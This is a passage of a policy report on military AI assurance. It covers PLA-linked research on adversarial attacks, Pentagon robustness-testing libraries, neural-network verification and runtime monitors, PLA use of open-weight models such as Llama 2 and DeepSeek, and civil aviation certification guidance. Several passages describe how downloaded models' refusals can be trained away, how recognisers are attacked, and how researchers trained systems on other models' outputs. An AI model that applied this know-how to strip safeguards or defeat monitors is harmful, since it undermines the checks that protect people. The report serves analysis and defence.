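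The closest case in the House report is a 2025 paper on sequential decisions by researchers at Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two American universities. One of the paper's grants came from the US Navy and was for planning missions for swarms of autonomous systems that can withstand attack. The committee emphasises the military uses of the paper's mathematics, Markov decision processes. These are a textbook way to model choices whose outcomes are uncertain, so the mathematics alone is little evidence of what the Chinese authors gained.

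The dollar figures are an even poorer measure of shared knowledge. Stoff and colleagues report that $943.5 million in federal grants supported the 313 papers, or about $3 million per paper. They consider this an underestimate because some papers omit their grant numbers. But the total includes the recorded value of each grant, which may also have paid for work that involved no Chinese laboratory.

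### How to count the military share

All these counts measure contact with Americans, so they exclude a Chinese military laboratory that works alone, even if it publishes a hundred papers on adversarial attacks. To measure that laboratory's share of the field, a researcher would have to start with all the field's papers and then identify the authors' employers.

The search terms would need to go beyond "adversarial example", "adversarial patch" and "physical attack", since a paper on testing a target recogniser might use none of them. In Chinese, the usual term for an adversarial example, *duikang yangben*, begins with a word that also appears in the term for electronic countermeasures, so a search for that word alone would also return papers about jamming radars. Whatever the terms, somebody would have to read a random sample of the results to estimate how many are irrelevant, and test the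 search on papers already known to belong.

The next requirement is a list of institutions that records which definitions each one met and when. The list needs every version of each name. Only two of the 45 laboratories that Stoff and colleagues studied ever used "defense" in their English names; most used "national" or "state key" laboratory. Databases can also list only a laboratory's host university, so a defence researcher looks like any other member of staff.

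Some military ties don't appear in an institution's name. Stoff and colleagues found no current authoritative source that openly links the powder metallurgy laboratory to national defence, but classified it as a defence laboratory after studying its work. To check a single author, an investigator might compare the affiliation in an English paper with those in the same person's Chinese papers, or look up the grants. Matching people by name is risky because different Chinese names often look identical in the Latin alphabet.

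Chinese-language papers would be the hardest to count. The House committee reports that China has restricted foreign access to CNKI, its largest academic database. The observatory's database has more than 280 million articles, but only 3% of the abstracts are in Chinese, the most common language after English. Military authors may well publish more in Chinese than civilians do, since their main readers are in China. If so, an English-only count would understate their share.

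This illustrative example uses invented figures. A search finds 1,000 English-language papers on adversarial machine learning with Chinese authors. Each paper enters the table at the narrowest definition it meets.

| Definition of "military-affiliated" | Papers added | Running total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA academies and institutes | 40 | 40 | 4% |
| Plus designated defence laboratories and arms companies | 50 | 90 | 9% |
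| Plus the Seven Sons universities | 130 | 220 | 22% |
| Plus other universities that SASTIND co-administers | 200 | 420 | 42% |

Depending on the definition, the military-affiliated share of the same 1,000 papers could be reported as 4% or 42%. If the researcher then gains access to 500 papers in Chinese, 100 of them by PLA authors, the share under the same narrowest definition rises to 140 out of 1,500, or 9.3%. The result also depends on how papers are counted. If PLA staff make up a third of the authors on each of the original 40 papers, and credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors, PLA staff are credited with only about 13 papers.

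A count should therefore report each row separately. The first two rows are the most useful for judging how much the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers take part in open research. The last row would mostly reflect how many Chinese technical universities have an official defence link.

### What authorship shows

A paper that builds on earlier work, as the academy's camouflage team's did, is good evidence that its authors obtained and understood that work. Even a few such papers would show that a military institution can read and extend the civilian literature.

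Publication counts don't show whether research reached a weapon. Researchers publish for many reasons, including promotion, and a paper may appear years after the work. Joint papers are even harder to interpret, because the author list doesn't show who contributed what. Stoff and colleagues call publication data a "crude measure" for this reason. The observatory warns against using its counts to decide which country is ahead, and The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* describes a count of highly cited papers as a measure of research effort, not of a country's present technology.

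Author counts also leave out people who use the research without publishing. An engineer who uses a published attack to test a Chinese drone doesn't need to write about it. If a PLA institute published 20 papers on adversarial patches one year and none the next, it might have lost interest, or it might have found a use for the patches and classified the work.

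## What do open testing tools and open-weight models carry across?

Software that runs a test includes small choices that a paper describing the test leaves out, and getting one wrong can spoil the result. Suppose an engineer reads about the one-step attack and writes a program to try it on the toy recogniser with 10,000 pixels. A limit of 2 units on a 255-unit scale equals about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the engineer enters 0.008 but feeds in images on the 255-unit scale, the attack lowers a score of 150 by about 0.8 instead of 200, and the recogniser looks robust when it isn't. An engineer who downloads working code gets the correct scaling, along with many similar decisions that a paper may not mention.

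### Libraries for testing robustness

The Pentagon has paid for some of this software and released it. In December 2021, its research agency, DARPA, announced public tools from GARD, a program to defend AI against deception (DARPA 2021). DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception* lists IBM, Google Research, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago among the tools' builders. Their Armory platform runs repeatable evaluations of defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) helps developers test and defend their models against a range of attacks, and APRICOT, a dataset of adversarial patches, lets different teams compare results.

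To test a recogniser with such a library, an engineer first writes a short piece of code that gives the library access to the model's answers and gradients. The library then attacks each test image within a chosen limit and counts the answers that stay correct. If the recogniser gets 920 of 1,000 clean images right but 310 of the attacked ones, its accuracy falls from 92% to 31%. Repeating the test after adversarial training shows whether the training helped.

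An attacker can run the same program and keep the altered images, but would still face the problems the camouflage researchers had when printing a pattern for a real truck.

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) covers more of a tester's routine. MITRE's *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools* describes it as a suite of compatible programs from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), one program uses a model's own answers to find test images that people may have labelled wrongly. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect recogniser scores only 97%. Another program writes the test report in PowerPoint. A platform called RAVEN bundles open-source tools for teams with no testing infrastructure and can run on a local machine.

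Some of the JATIC software is itself public. Kitware, one of the contractors, says in *CDAO JATIC* that anyone may use, extend and modify its two toolkits. One tests how natural changes to an image affect a model's performance. The other draws saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Kitware wants to combine them to explain failures. A map might show, for example, that a recogniser finds tanks by their dust trails, which would explain why it misses parked ones. IBM has also made an open-source extension of ART for Pentagon uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*.

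A Chinese test team could therefore run software that American contractors wrote for the Pentagon's testers. The team would have to supply the recogniser, the images and the pass mark. The library can show that accuracy falls to 31% under attack, but someone has to decide whether an enemy could carry out that attack and whether 31% is good enough.

Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this happens unless the team published a paper that named the library, as the Academy of Military Science's camouflage team named its simulator and detectors.

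### Proving what a small network will do

Where a robustness test can only look for errors, a verifier tries to prove that there are none by treating the network as a set of equations. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In a common design, called a ReLU, it passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise passes on zero. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons a and b:

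a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), output y = a + b.

A tester wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying a million values of x would leave the values between them untested. A quick method works out the range of each neuron separately. Since a and b both lie between 0 and 1, y can't exceed 2. This limit is too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that a and b are never large together. An exact method splits the problem into cases. When x is zero or positive, b is 0 and y equals x, so y is at most 1. When x is negative, a is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

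Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a verifier that avoids much of the work of checking them. It looks for an input that violates the property while temporarily allowing mismatches between some neurons' inputs and outputs. It then repairs the mismatches, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. The verifier produces either a proof that the property holds or a specific input that violates it, which an engineer can study.

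The researchers tried the verifier on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. Its developers had used a table that linked sensor measurements to advice and took up more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A neural network needs much less, but nobody can check its advice by looking up an entry. Users might instead want proof that, for example, the network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead. The verifier could prove such properties for networks that had about 13,000 parameters, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022).

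The drone's recogniser is much harder to verify. Image networks commonly have millions of parameters, and while an engineer can express "close ahead" as a range of distances and angles, there is no comparable formula for "this picture contains a tank". The verifier could still try to prove local robustness around a particular picture. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which many image recognisers use. This may help with size but not with the missing formula.

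A rival that obtains a verifier can check small controllers thoroughly but target recognition only to a limited extent. It must also write its own properties for the verifier to check, which may take more expertise than running the software if the weapon is new.

### Letting a simple controller take over

When engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they can use runtime assurance. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the usual design, called Simplex. A complex controller normally flies the drone, and a decision module switches to a simple safety controller when the drone is about to leave its safe limits. The safety controller performs less well, but engineers can test it exhaustively. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that in Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the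 safety controller performs a fixed roll and pull.

The switch has to come early enough. If a drone flies towards a wall at speed v, takes time t to react and can brake at a rate a, the safety controller must take over at a distance of at least

D = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, D is 4 + 40 = 44 metres. If a heavier load cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, D rises to 54 metres, and a drone that still switches at 44 metres will hit the wall. A very large margin would avoid this but interrupt many harmless flights. The formula is public, but the braking figure has to come from tests of that particular drone.

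Newer designs relax the requirement that engineers verify the safety controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced this verification with checks during operation. In their case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the approach to perception as well as control. Such monitoring complements testing and verification because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues, no work before deployment can anticipate everything a system will meet.

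A monitor can only enforce limits that it can measure. It could keep the Ukrainian drone inside a permitted area, but it couldn't detect that the recogniser had mistaken a bus for a tank unless it had another sensor or a second recogniser. Runtime assurance is therefore one of the less worrying things for a rival to learn. A boundary monitor keeps drones out of the wrong airspace without improving their aim, although a drone that crashes less often is available for more attacks.

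The software matters less for the Simplex design than for robustness testing, because an engineer can understand the design from a paper and has to work out the safe limits anew for each aircraft.

### What downloaded weights contain

Open-weight models carry across a finished system without most of the records of how its developer made and checked it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. According to ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, their developers publish the weights and the code for running them but keep the complete training data private.

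Meta's Llama 2 13B consists of about 13 billion numbers that determine how the model responds, including any behaviour left by safety training. If the developer trained the model to refuse requests for help with a bomb, the downloaded copy will usually refuse too. But the numbers don't show which training examples produced the refusal, how often it failed in tests or why the developer chose to have the model refuse some requests and not others. The developer may publish some of this separately. Otherwise, a user can test the model's behaviour but can't recover the earlier test results.

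Users can also alter that behaviour by training the model further on their own examples. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that Meta's policy for Llama 3 prohibits military applications but is hard to enforce once people have the model. A military that wants advice on targets would probably train the refusals away. Any test results it had from the developer would then describe a different model, so it would have to test its own version.

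### What the PLA has done with open-weight models

The best-known Chinese military use of an American open-weight model is ChatBIT. A June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, described how they had built it on Llama 2 13B. The Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024) describes a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence forbade military use, as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes. The reported work concerned capability. The researchers wanted accurate and reliable information, but that aim isn't a procedure for checking whether the model provides it.

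Since 2025 the evidence has mostly involved Chinese models. A Reuters review of papers, patents and procurement records, published in Taipei Times (2025), describes the P60, a vehicle from the state arms company Norinco that runs on DeepSeek. BusinessWorld's version of the same story reports a dozen PLA tenders that year for DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of such documents over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

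In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published more of these records in a joint report. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a July notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where it was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The tenders show that the PLA wanted to buy capability, but the committees didn't identify a live operation that used the model.

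DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so its models don't bring American assurance knowledge to the PLA the way an American test library could. But AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, even though those models' weights are private. Training a system to imitate another model's answers still doesn't give the researchers evidence that the answers are right.

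Some PLA-linked writing on DeepSeek did concern assurance. Jamestown describes authors who found that one version sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations from defence research institutes reported varying delays, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests on too few cases. The last fault is serious because small tests can miss dangerous behaviour. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of situations, a test with 20 independent scenarios has a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰). With 100 scenarios, the chance falls below 1%.

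These authors had to test the downloaded model themselves to find out whether it was fit for military use. Other PLA-linked authors proposed watermark tracing and multifactor authentication to secure the models. These measures can help show where a copy came from or who is using it, but not whether its advice about targets is sound.

The PLA may be able to get missing information directly from a Chinese developer. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had made several visits to the headquarters of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but didn't report what the visitors discussed. A military visitor could ask Zhipu's engineers how they had tested a model and which failures worried them. The ChatBIT team probably didn't have that opportunity with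 Meta.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

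Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the best open model on 1 May matched a closed model that had led until 1 January, the lag that day was four months. An open model counted as a match if it beat the closed model in as few as 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would raise the average lag to six months.

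The lag may be even longer than that. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that leading laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had put the cyber lag at 4–7 months that summer, down from 6–10 in earlier tests.

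Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so none of these figures measures the gap between China and the United States in military AI. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. The PLA therefore had less reason to build on American weights than when the ChatBIT team chose Llama.

The index also measures how well models solve problems, but two models with the same score can differ in how often they fail under jamming or how well their owners understand those failures. A military may need much longer than the four-month lag to learn about these differences. If a PLA institute takes a year to test a model, testing delays its use more than waiting for the weights does.

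Foreign militaries may soon have fewer Chinese models to download. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen without releasing the weights. China's commerce ministry had also drafted export rules that could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. The PLA could still get such models from the companies that make them.

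## Can an air force use civil aviation guidance on machine learning?

An air force can follow much of the civil guidance on machine learning for tasks that military and civil aircraft share, such as navigation and landing, but the guidance is much less useful for recognising targets or releasing weapons. Aviation regulators publish detailed guidance on how to produce evidence that a model is fit for its job, which open weights don't come with. Britain's military aviation regulator already refers applicants to the civil guidance, but there appears to be no public record of an air force using it to approve a machine-learning component.

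### Why regulators publish guidance

Before a new aircraft design enters service, a regulator must certify that it meets the safety rules. The rules mostly state required results, such as how rarely a dangerous failure may occur. Certification guidance explains what evidence the regulator will accept. Manufacturers need to know this before they spend years on a design, and regulators in other countries need to know it before they accept the result. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), warn that if regulators can't agree on a common process, manufacturers will have to certify the same system twice. The cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

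Established software guidance is a poor fit for neural networks. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement and check that their tests have run all of it. A network's weights come from training data and don't correspond to any requirement, and a single test can run every neuron. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore added a process called learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning itself, so that the component meets its requirements and works on inputs that weren't in its training data.

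### The five steps of learning assurance

Engineers call the process "W-shaped" because it joins two V-shaped sequences of design and checking, one for the learned model and one for the version that flies. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), by De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space, applies the first V to a hypothetical system. The system uses a tanker's cameras to find the aircraft coming in behind it to refuel.

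The team first defines the operating conditions, called the operational design domain. The refuelling system has to find F-15s and F-16s over sea and desert, in clear and cloudy skies. The team also works out what an error could do and assigns an assurance level, from A for components whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. The refuelling system is level D, for minor effects.

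The team then sets quotas for the data based on these conditions. In the main image sets, 30% of pictures show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% neither, and each of four kinds of lighting appears in a quarter of them. No image may appear in both the training set and a test set. Flight-test videos don't cover all the conditions, so the team adds simulated images.

Next, the developers train the network and record its structure, loss function and settings, so that an auditor can find out how they produced each version. They finish training before delivery, and the network doesn't go on learning in flight.

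The team verifies the model on images set aside for testing. It uses separate test sets to measure the model's performance on new pictures, its robustness when the refuelling boom hides part of the aircraft, and how well it estimates its own uncertainty. The score depends on how closely the model's box around an aircraft matches the correct one. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels but the model's is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.67. The example's requirement averages results over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box would pass only the four lowest.

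Finally, the team verifies the implementation, because the aircraft's computer may handle numbers differently from the training computer. The toy recogniser from earlier has weights of +0.01 and −0.01. If the flight computer stores weights only in steps of 1/32, or about 0.03, all of them round to zero and the recogniser never reports a vehicle, even though the trained model would have passed every test.

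*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. An air force that downloads EASA's guidance therefore gets a thorough list of the evidence it needs but must work out how to produce it.

### How much testing is enough?

In a 2021 paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA called it the main challenge to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on unseen operational data. Statistics can provide a guarantee of this kind for a finished model. Suppose testers run it on n images and it gets a share q of them wrong, while its true error rate over all the images it could meet is p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

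P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To keep this probability at or below a chosen value δ, the testers need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an estimate within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives about 38,000 images. If the model gets 2% of them wrong, the testers can conclude that its true error rate is between 1% and 3%. An estimate ten times as precise would require a hundred times as many images.

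The images also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 38,000 of them in 21 minutes, but they may all show the same aircraft in the same light. The result also does not hold for each condition separately. To know the error rate to within 0.01 in each of the four kinds of lighting, the testers need 38,000 images of each, or 152,000. If they use the same test images to choose the best of 1,000 candidate models, they need about 73,000 images instead of 38,000 for the overall error rate, because one candidate may have done well by luck.

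Very rare failures are far harder to measure. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ (lambda), the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, this probability must be no more than 5% when λ is 10⁻⁹. That gives

T ≥ ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours.

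A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to complete the test. If one failure occurred, the required flight time would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Regulators therefore can't rely on testing alone, and they also want evidence about how the developer built the system. Adding a conventional monitor, as in the runtime assurance designs described earlier, is another way to reduce the testing burden. If the learned component fails at most once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses at most one in 100,000 of those failures, a failure gets past both at most once in a billion hours. The team could show each rate with 95% confidence by running the component for 30,000 hours without a failure and having the monitor catch all of 300,000 simulated failures. This works only if the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

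### The state of the rules in late 2026

EASA's most developed guidance is the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA invited comments on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026).

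These documents cover more than EASA is ready to approve. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only components trained in advance on labelled examples, and will accept none at assurance levels A or B.

A joint standard from two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the same W-shaped process in more detail, but it is late. The standard is numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for the two highest levels.

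The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* still appears to be in its first version, from 2024. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, pointed out that the roadmap, unlike EASA's, contains no timetable. The best-documented application is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial, at level D, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules.

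The FAA also thinks the draft joint standard puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on measuring the finished model, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

Foreign readers probably learn less from the American approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues urge both regulators to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI, which suggests that much of what the regulators learn from individual projects stays with them and the applicants.

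### Chinese readers of the European guidance

Chinese civil aviation engineers have built on EASA's guidance. *Safety assessment for airborne CNN classifier based on conditional Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites both of EASA's AI roadmaps and an EASA report on assuring neural networks. The team came from the Civil Aviation University of China and the design institute of COMAC, the state-owned airliner manufacturer. They worked within ARP4761, an SAE standard for assessing the safety of aircraft systems.

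The paper aims to quantify a neural network's uncertainty so that it can be included in an ordinary safety calculation. It describes a change to the training method that gives a tighter limit on the network's error on new data, then combines that limit with the reliability of the hardware. The test case is a network that recognises interference with satellite navigation. A military aircraft could use the same function, but the paper doesn't describe any military use.

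There is less evidence of Chinese participation in writing the guidance. None of the five officers on EUROCAE's page for the joint committee represents a Chinese organisation, though Chinese engineers could still be ordinary members. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports in *China Issued Opinions on Promoting "AI+ Civil Aviation"* that China's aviation regulator plans its own AI standards, including some for testing and certification.

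In September 2026 EASA also presented its approach at a conference for the heads of civil aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes China (EASA, 2026). It gave them a list of questions to ask applicants, such as how they chose and labelled their data and how they would notice declining performance in service. EASA offered the questions as reference points to adapt, and any military regulator could ask its own suppliers the same things.

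### Which assumptions fail in war?

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the test images come from the same conditions as the images the system will process in use. Suppose a recogniser gets 1% of images wrong in clear air and 20% in smoke. On a test set with 10% smoky images, its error rate is 2.9%. In a battle where 60% of images are smoky, it rises to 12.4%. More test images from the original mixture would only make the 2.9% estimate more precise.

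Unlike an airline, which can describe its routes to a supplier, an air force may have to keep its plans secret. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that a military customer might withhold operational details, so the supplier would work from the wrong operating conditions and therefore the wrong data. They suggest involving the customer in the training and making more use of simulated images. However, the error rate on simulated images may differ from the rate in the air.

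An adversary causes a different problem because it can choose the inputs. A 1% error rate is reassuring when errors occur at random, but an enemy that learns which decoy causes them can deploy as many as it can afford. In their second example, a target recogniser for a drone, de Cacqueray and colleagues require decoys in 10% of the images in most datasets and 40% in the robustness test, but an enemy doesn't have to keep to either share. The billion-hour calculation fails for a similar reason, since an enemy that finds one way to make a system fail can repeat it against every aircraft of that type.

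Civil certification also assumes that the task stays much the same. If engineers change the computer that runs a model, they have to work out which parts of the assurance process to repeat, and a retrained model needs new tests. A team that can collect 2,000 independent labelled images a week needs 19 weeks to gather the 38,000 required for an estimate within 0.01. An estimate within 0.03 requires about 4,200 images, which takes just over two weeks. An air force facing a new decoy might reasonably choose the rougher estimate. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect that the process in the draft standard may need to change because military updates may be too frequent for it.

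Finally, a civil regulator is independent of the airline that wants to fly the aircraft. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, which each European country regulates for itself. Britain's Military Aviation Authority is part of the Ministry of Defence, which also buys and flies the aircraft. The authority may still be strict, but in a war the ministry has a strong reason to accept weaker evidence. A delay can also lead to deaths if the old equipment is worse.

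### Which military uses does the guidance fit?

The guidance fits best when a military aircraft is doing a civil job. A transport aircraft landing at its home base has to find the runway in the same weather and light as an airliner. Engineers can photograph the approach as often as they like, and the pilot can take over if smoke covers the runway. Much peacetime navigation is similar, although an adversary may jam the signals.

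Collision avoidance also carries over, and the verification of ACAS Xu shows how thoroughly engineers can check a small network for this job. But military aircraft often fly close together, so a system with civil limits would raise alarms during formation flying or refuelling. An air force would have to set new limits and repeat the tests. A network that could fly an aircraft into the ground would also probably be at level A or B, the highest assurance levels, which neither EASA nor the joint standard is ready to cover.

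The learning-assurance process can organise work on target recognition, but its safety grading goes badly wrong there. De Cacqueray and colleagues at Airbus give their target recogniser level E, the lowest, because it doesn't affect flight safety and a human operator makes the decisions. A civil safety assessment covers danger to the aircraft and to people nearby, not the danger that an operator will trust a wrong label and attack a bus. The recogniser would therefore need the least evidence, even though its mistakes could kill the most people. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend following the process because it would make the recogniser more effective.

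They conclude that the process is highly relevant to both of their examples. That is convincing for the sequence of steps, since a target recogniser also needs defined conditions, separate test data and a check of the final software. But they present both examples as illustrations, and neither produced test results. The recogniser's error rate, measured at the end of the process, could become misleading as soon as the enemy changed its decoys.

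Civil guidance is even less suited to weapon release. It treats harm to people as an accident to prevent, so it contains no test of whether an attack is lawful or whether the expected civilian deaths are acceptable. An air force could use the guidance to check that a weapon separates cleanly from the aircraft, but it would need other rules for deciding when to release it.

A rival air force that follows the guidance would mainly get safer flying, though more reliable aerial refueling would also let its fighters and bombers fly farther.

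### Has any air force used it?

Britain has come closest on the public record. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (February 2024) stated that aviation lacked the necessary AI standards and told applicants to keep using the existing principles. It didn't mention EASA's first guidance on machine learning, published three years earlier.

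The Military Aviation Authority changed its advice in October 2025. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists EASA's roadmap and concept paper and the unfinished joint standard among the guidance "available for consideration". It also lists a University of York method for building safety cases. The notice covers AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features, so it mostly concerns the uses that the civil guidance fits best.

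An applicant for a certified military aircraft has to agree its approach with the authority. The authority recommends that early projects use models that stay fixed after training, run them only within defined operating conditions, and add conventional monitors to limit what the whole system can do. For drones, the authority adjusts its scrutiny to the risk to life, and it suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches where systems that adapt in use leave gaps in the evidence.

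The notice doesn't require anyone to follow EASA, and it names no aircraft that the authority has approved in this way. An air force might not announce such an approval, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that none exists.

Elsewhere in Europe the work is at the research stage. In *Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation*, Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for certifying AI in air combat systems. Their first draft combines EASA's roadmap and concept paper with the American military's handbook of airworthiness criteria and established civil standards. They found that existing AI standards mostly cover less critical systems trained on labelled examples, so an air force certifying a learning system for combat would have to write much of the guidance itself.

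## What does China gain and contribute in international AI standards work?

China plays a larger part in writing general AI standards than it appears to play in writing the aviation one. It sends experts to the main international committee and leads one of the committee's working groups. China gets the resulting definitions and test procedures, which anyone can buy, and its experts also hear the arguments behind them. Users of the standards still have to make the hardest decisions themselves, such as how many errors to accept.

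### How the committee works

The committee's full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO and IEC are international standards organisations, JTC 1 is their joint committee for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 individual experts. The American body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, and ISO lists an American as chair until the end of 2027.

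A document begins as a proposal, and national bodies can ask people in their own countries to comment on it. BSI, the British body, did this for a proposed specification for controlling automated AI systems. A working group then writes drafts and circulates them for comment, and the national bodies vote. Voting on one standard on neural networks ran from July to October 2022, and the standard was published in August 2023.

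An international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against a standard would block it. China has one vote, so it can't pass or block a standard by itself. Its experts can have more influence by writing drafts and comments that other countries accept.

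### A robustness test in six steps

The committee's 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", including hardware failures as well as altered inputs. It groups ways of assessing robustness into statistical methods, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials, then describes a typical workflow.

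The test team first states its goals and how it will measure them. For the Ukrainian drone's recogniser, the goal might be to find at least 90% of vehicles in fog. The team then writes a testing protocol covering the methods, the test environment, the data and the unusual cases to include. It runs the tests outdoors, in simulation or both. It analyses the results with the measures it chose at the start, interprets them, and decides whether the recogniser met the goal. If it didn't, the team returns to whichever earlier step needs repair and may add goals, change the measures or plan new tests.

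An inexperienced team could misuse the option to go back. Suppose the recogniser really finds 88% of vehicles in fog, just below the 90% goal. In a test on 200 independent images, it has about a 23% chance of finding the 180 vehicles needed to pass. If the team runs the test on three fresh sets of 200 and keeps the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 54%. An experienced team would fix the number of attempts in advance.

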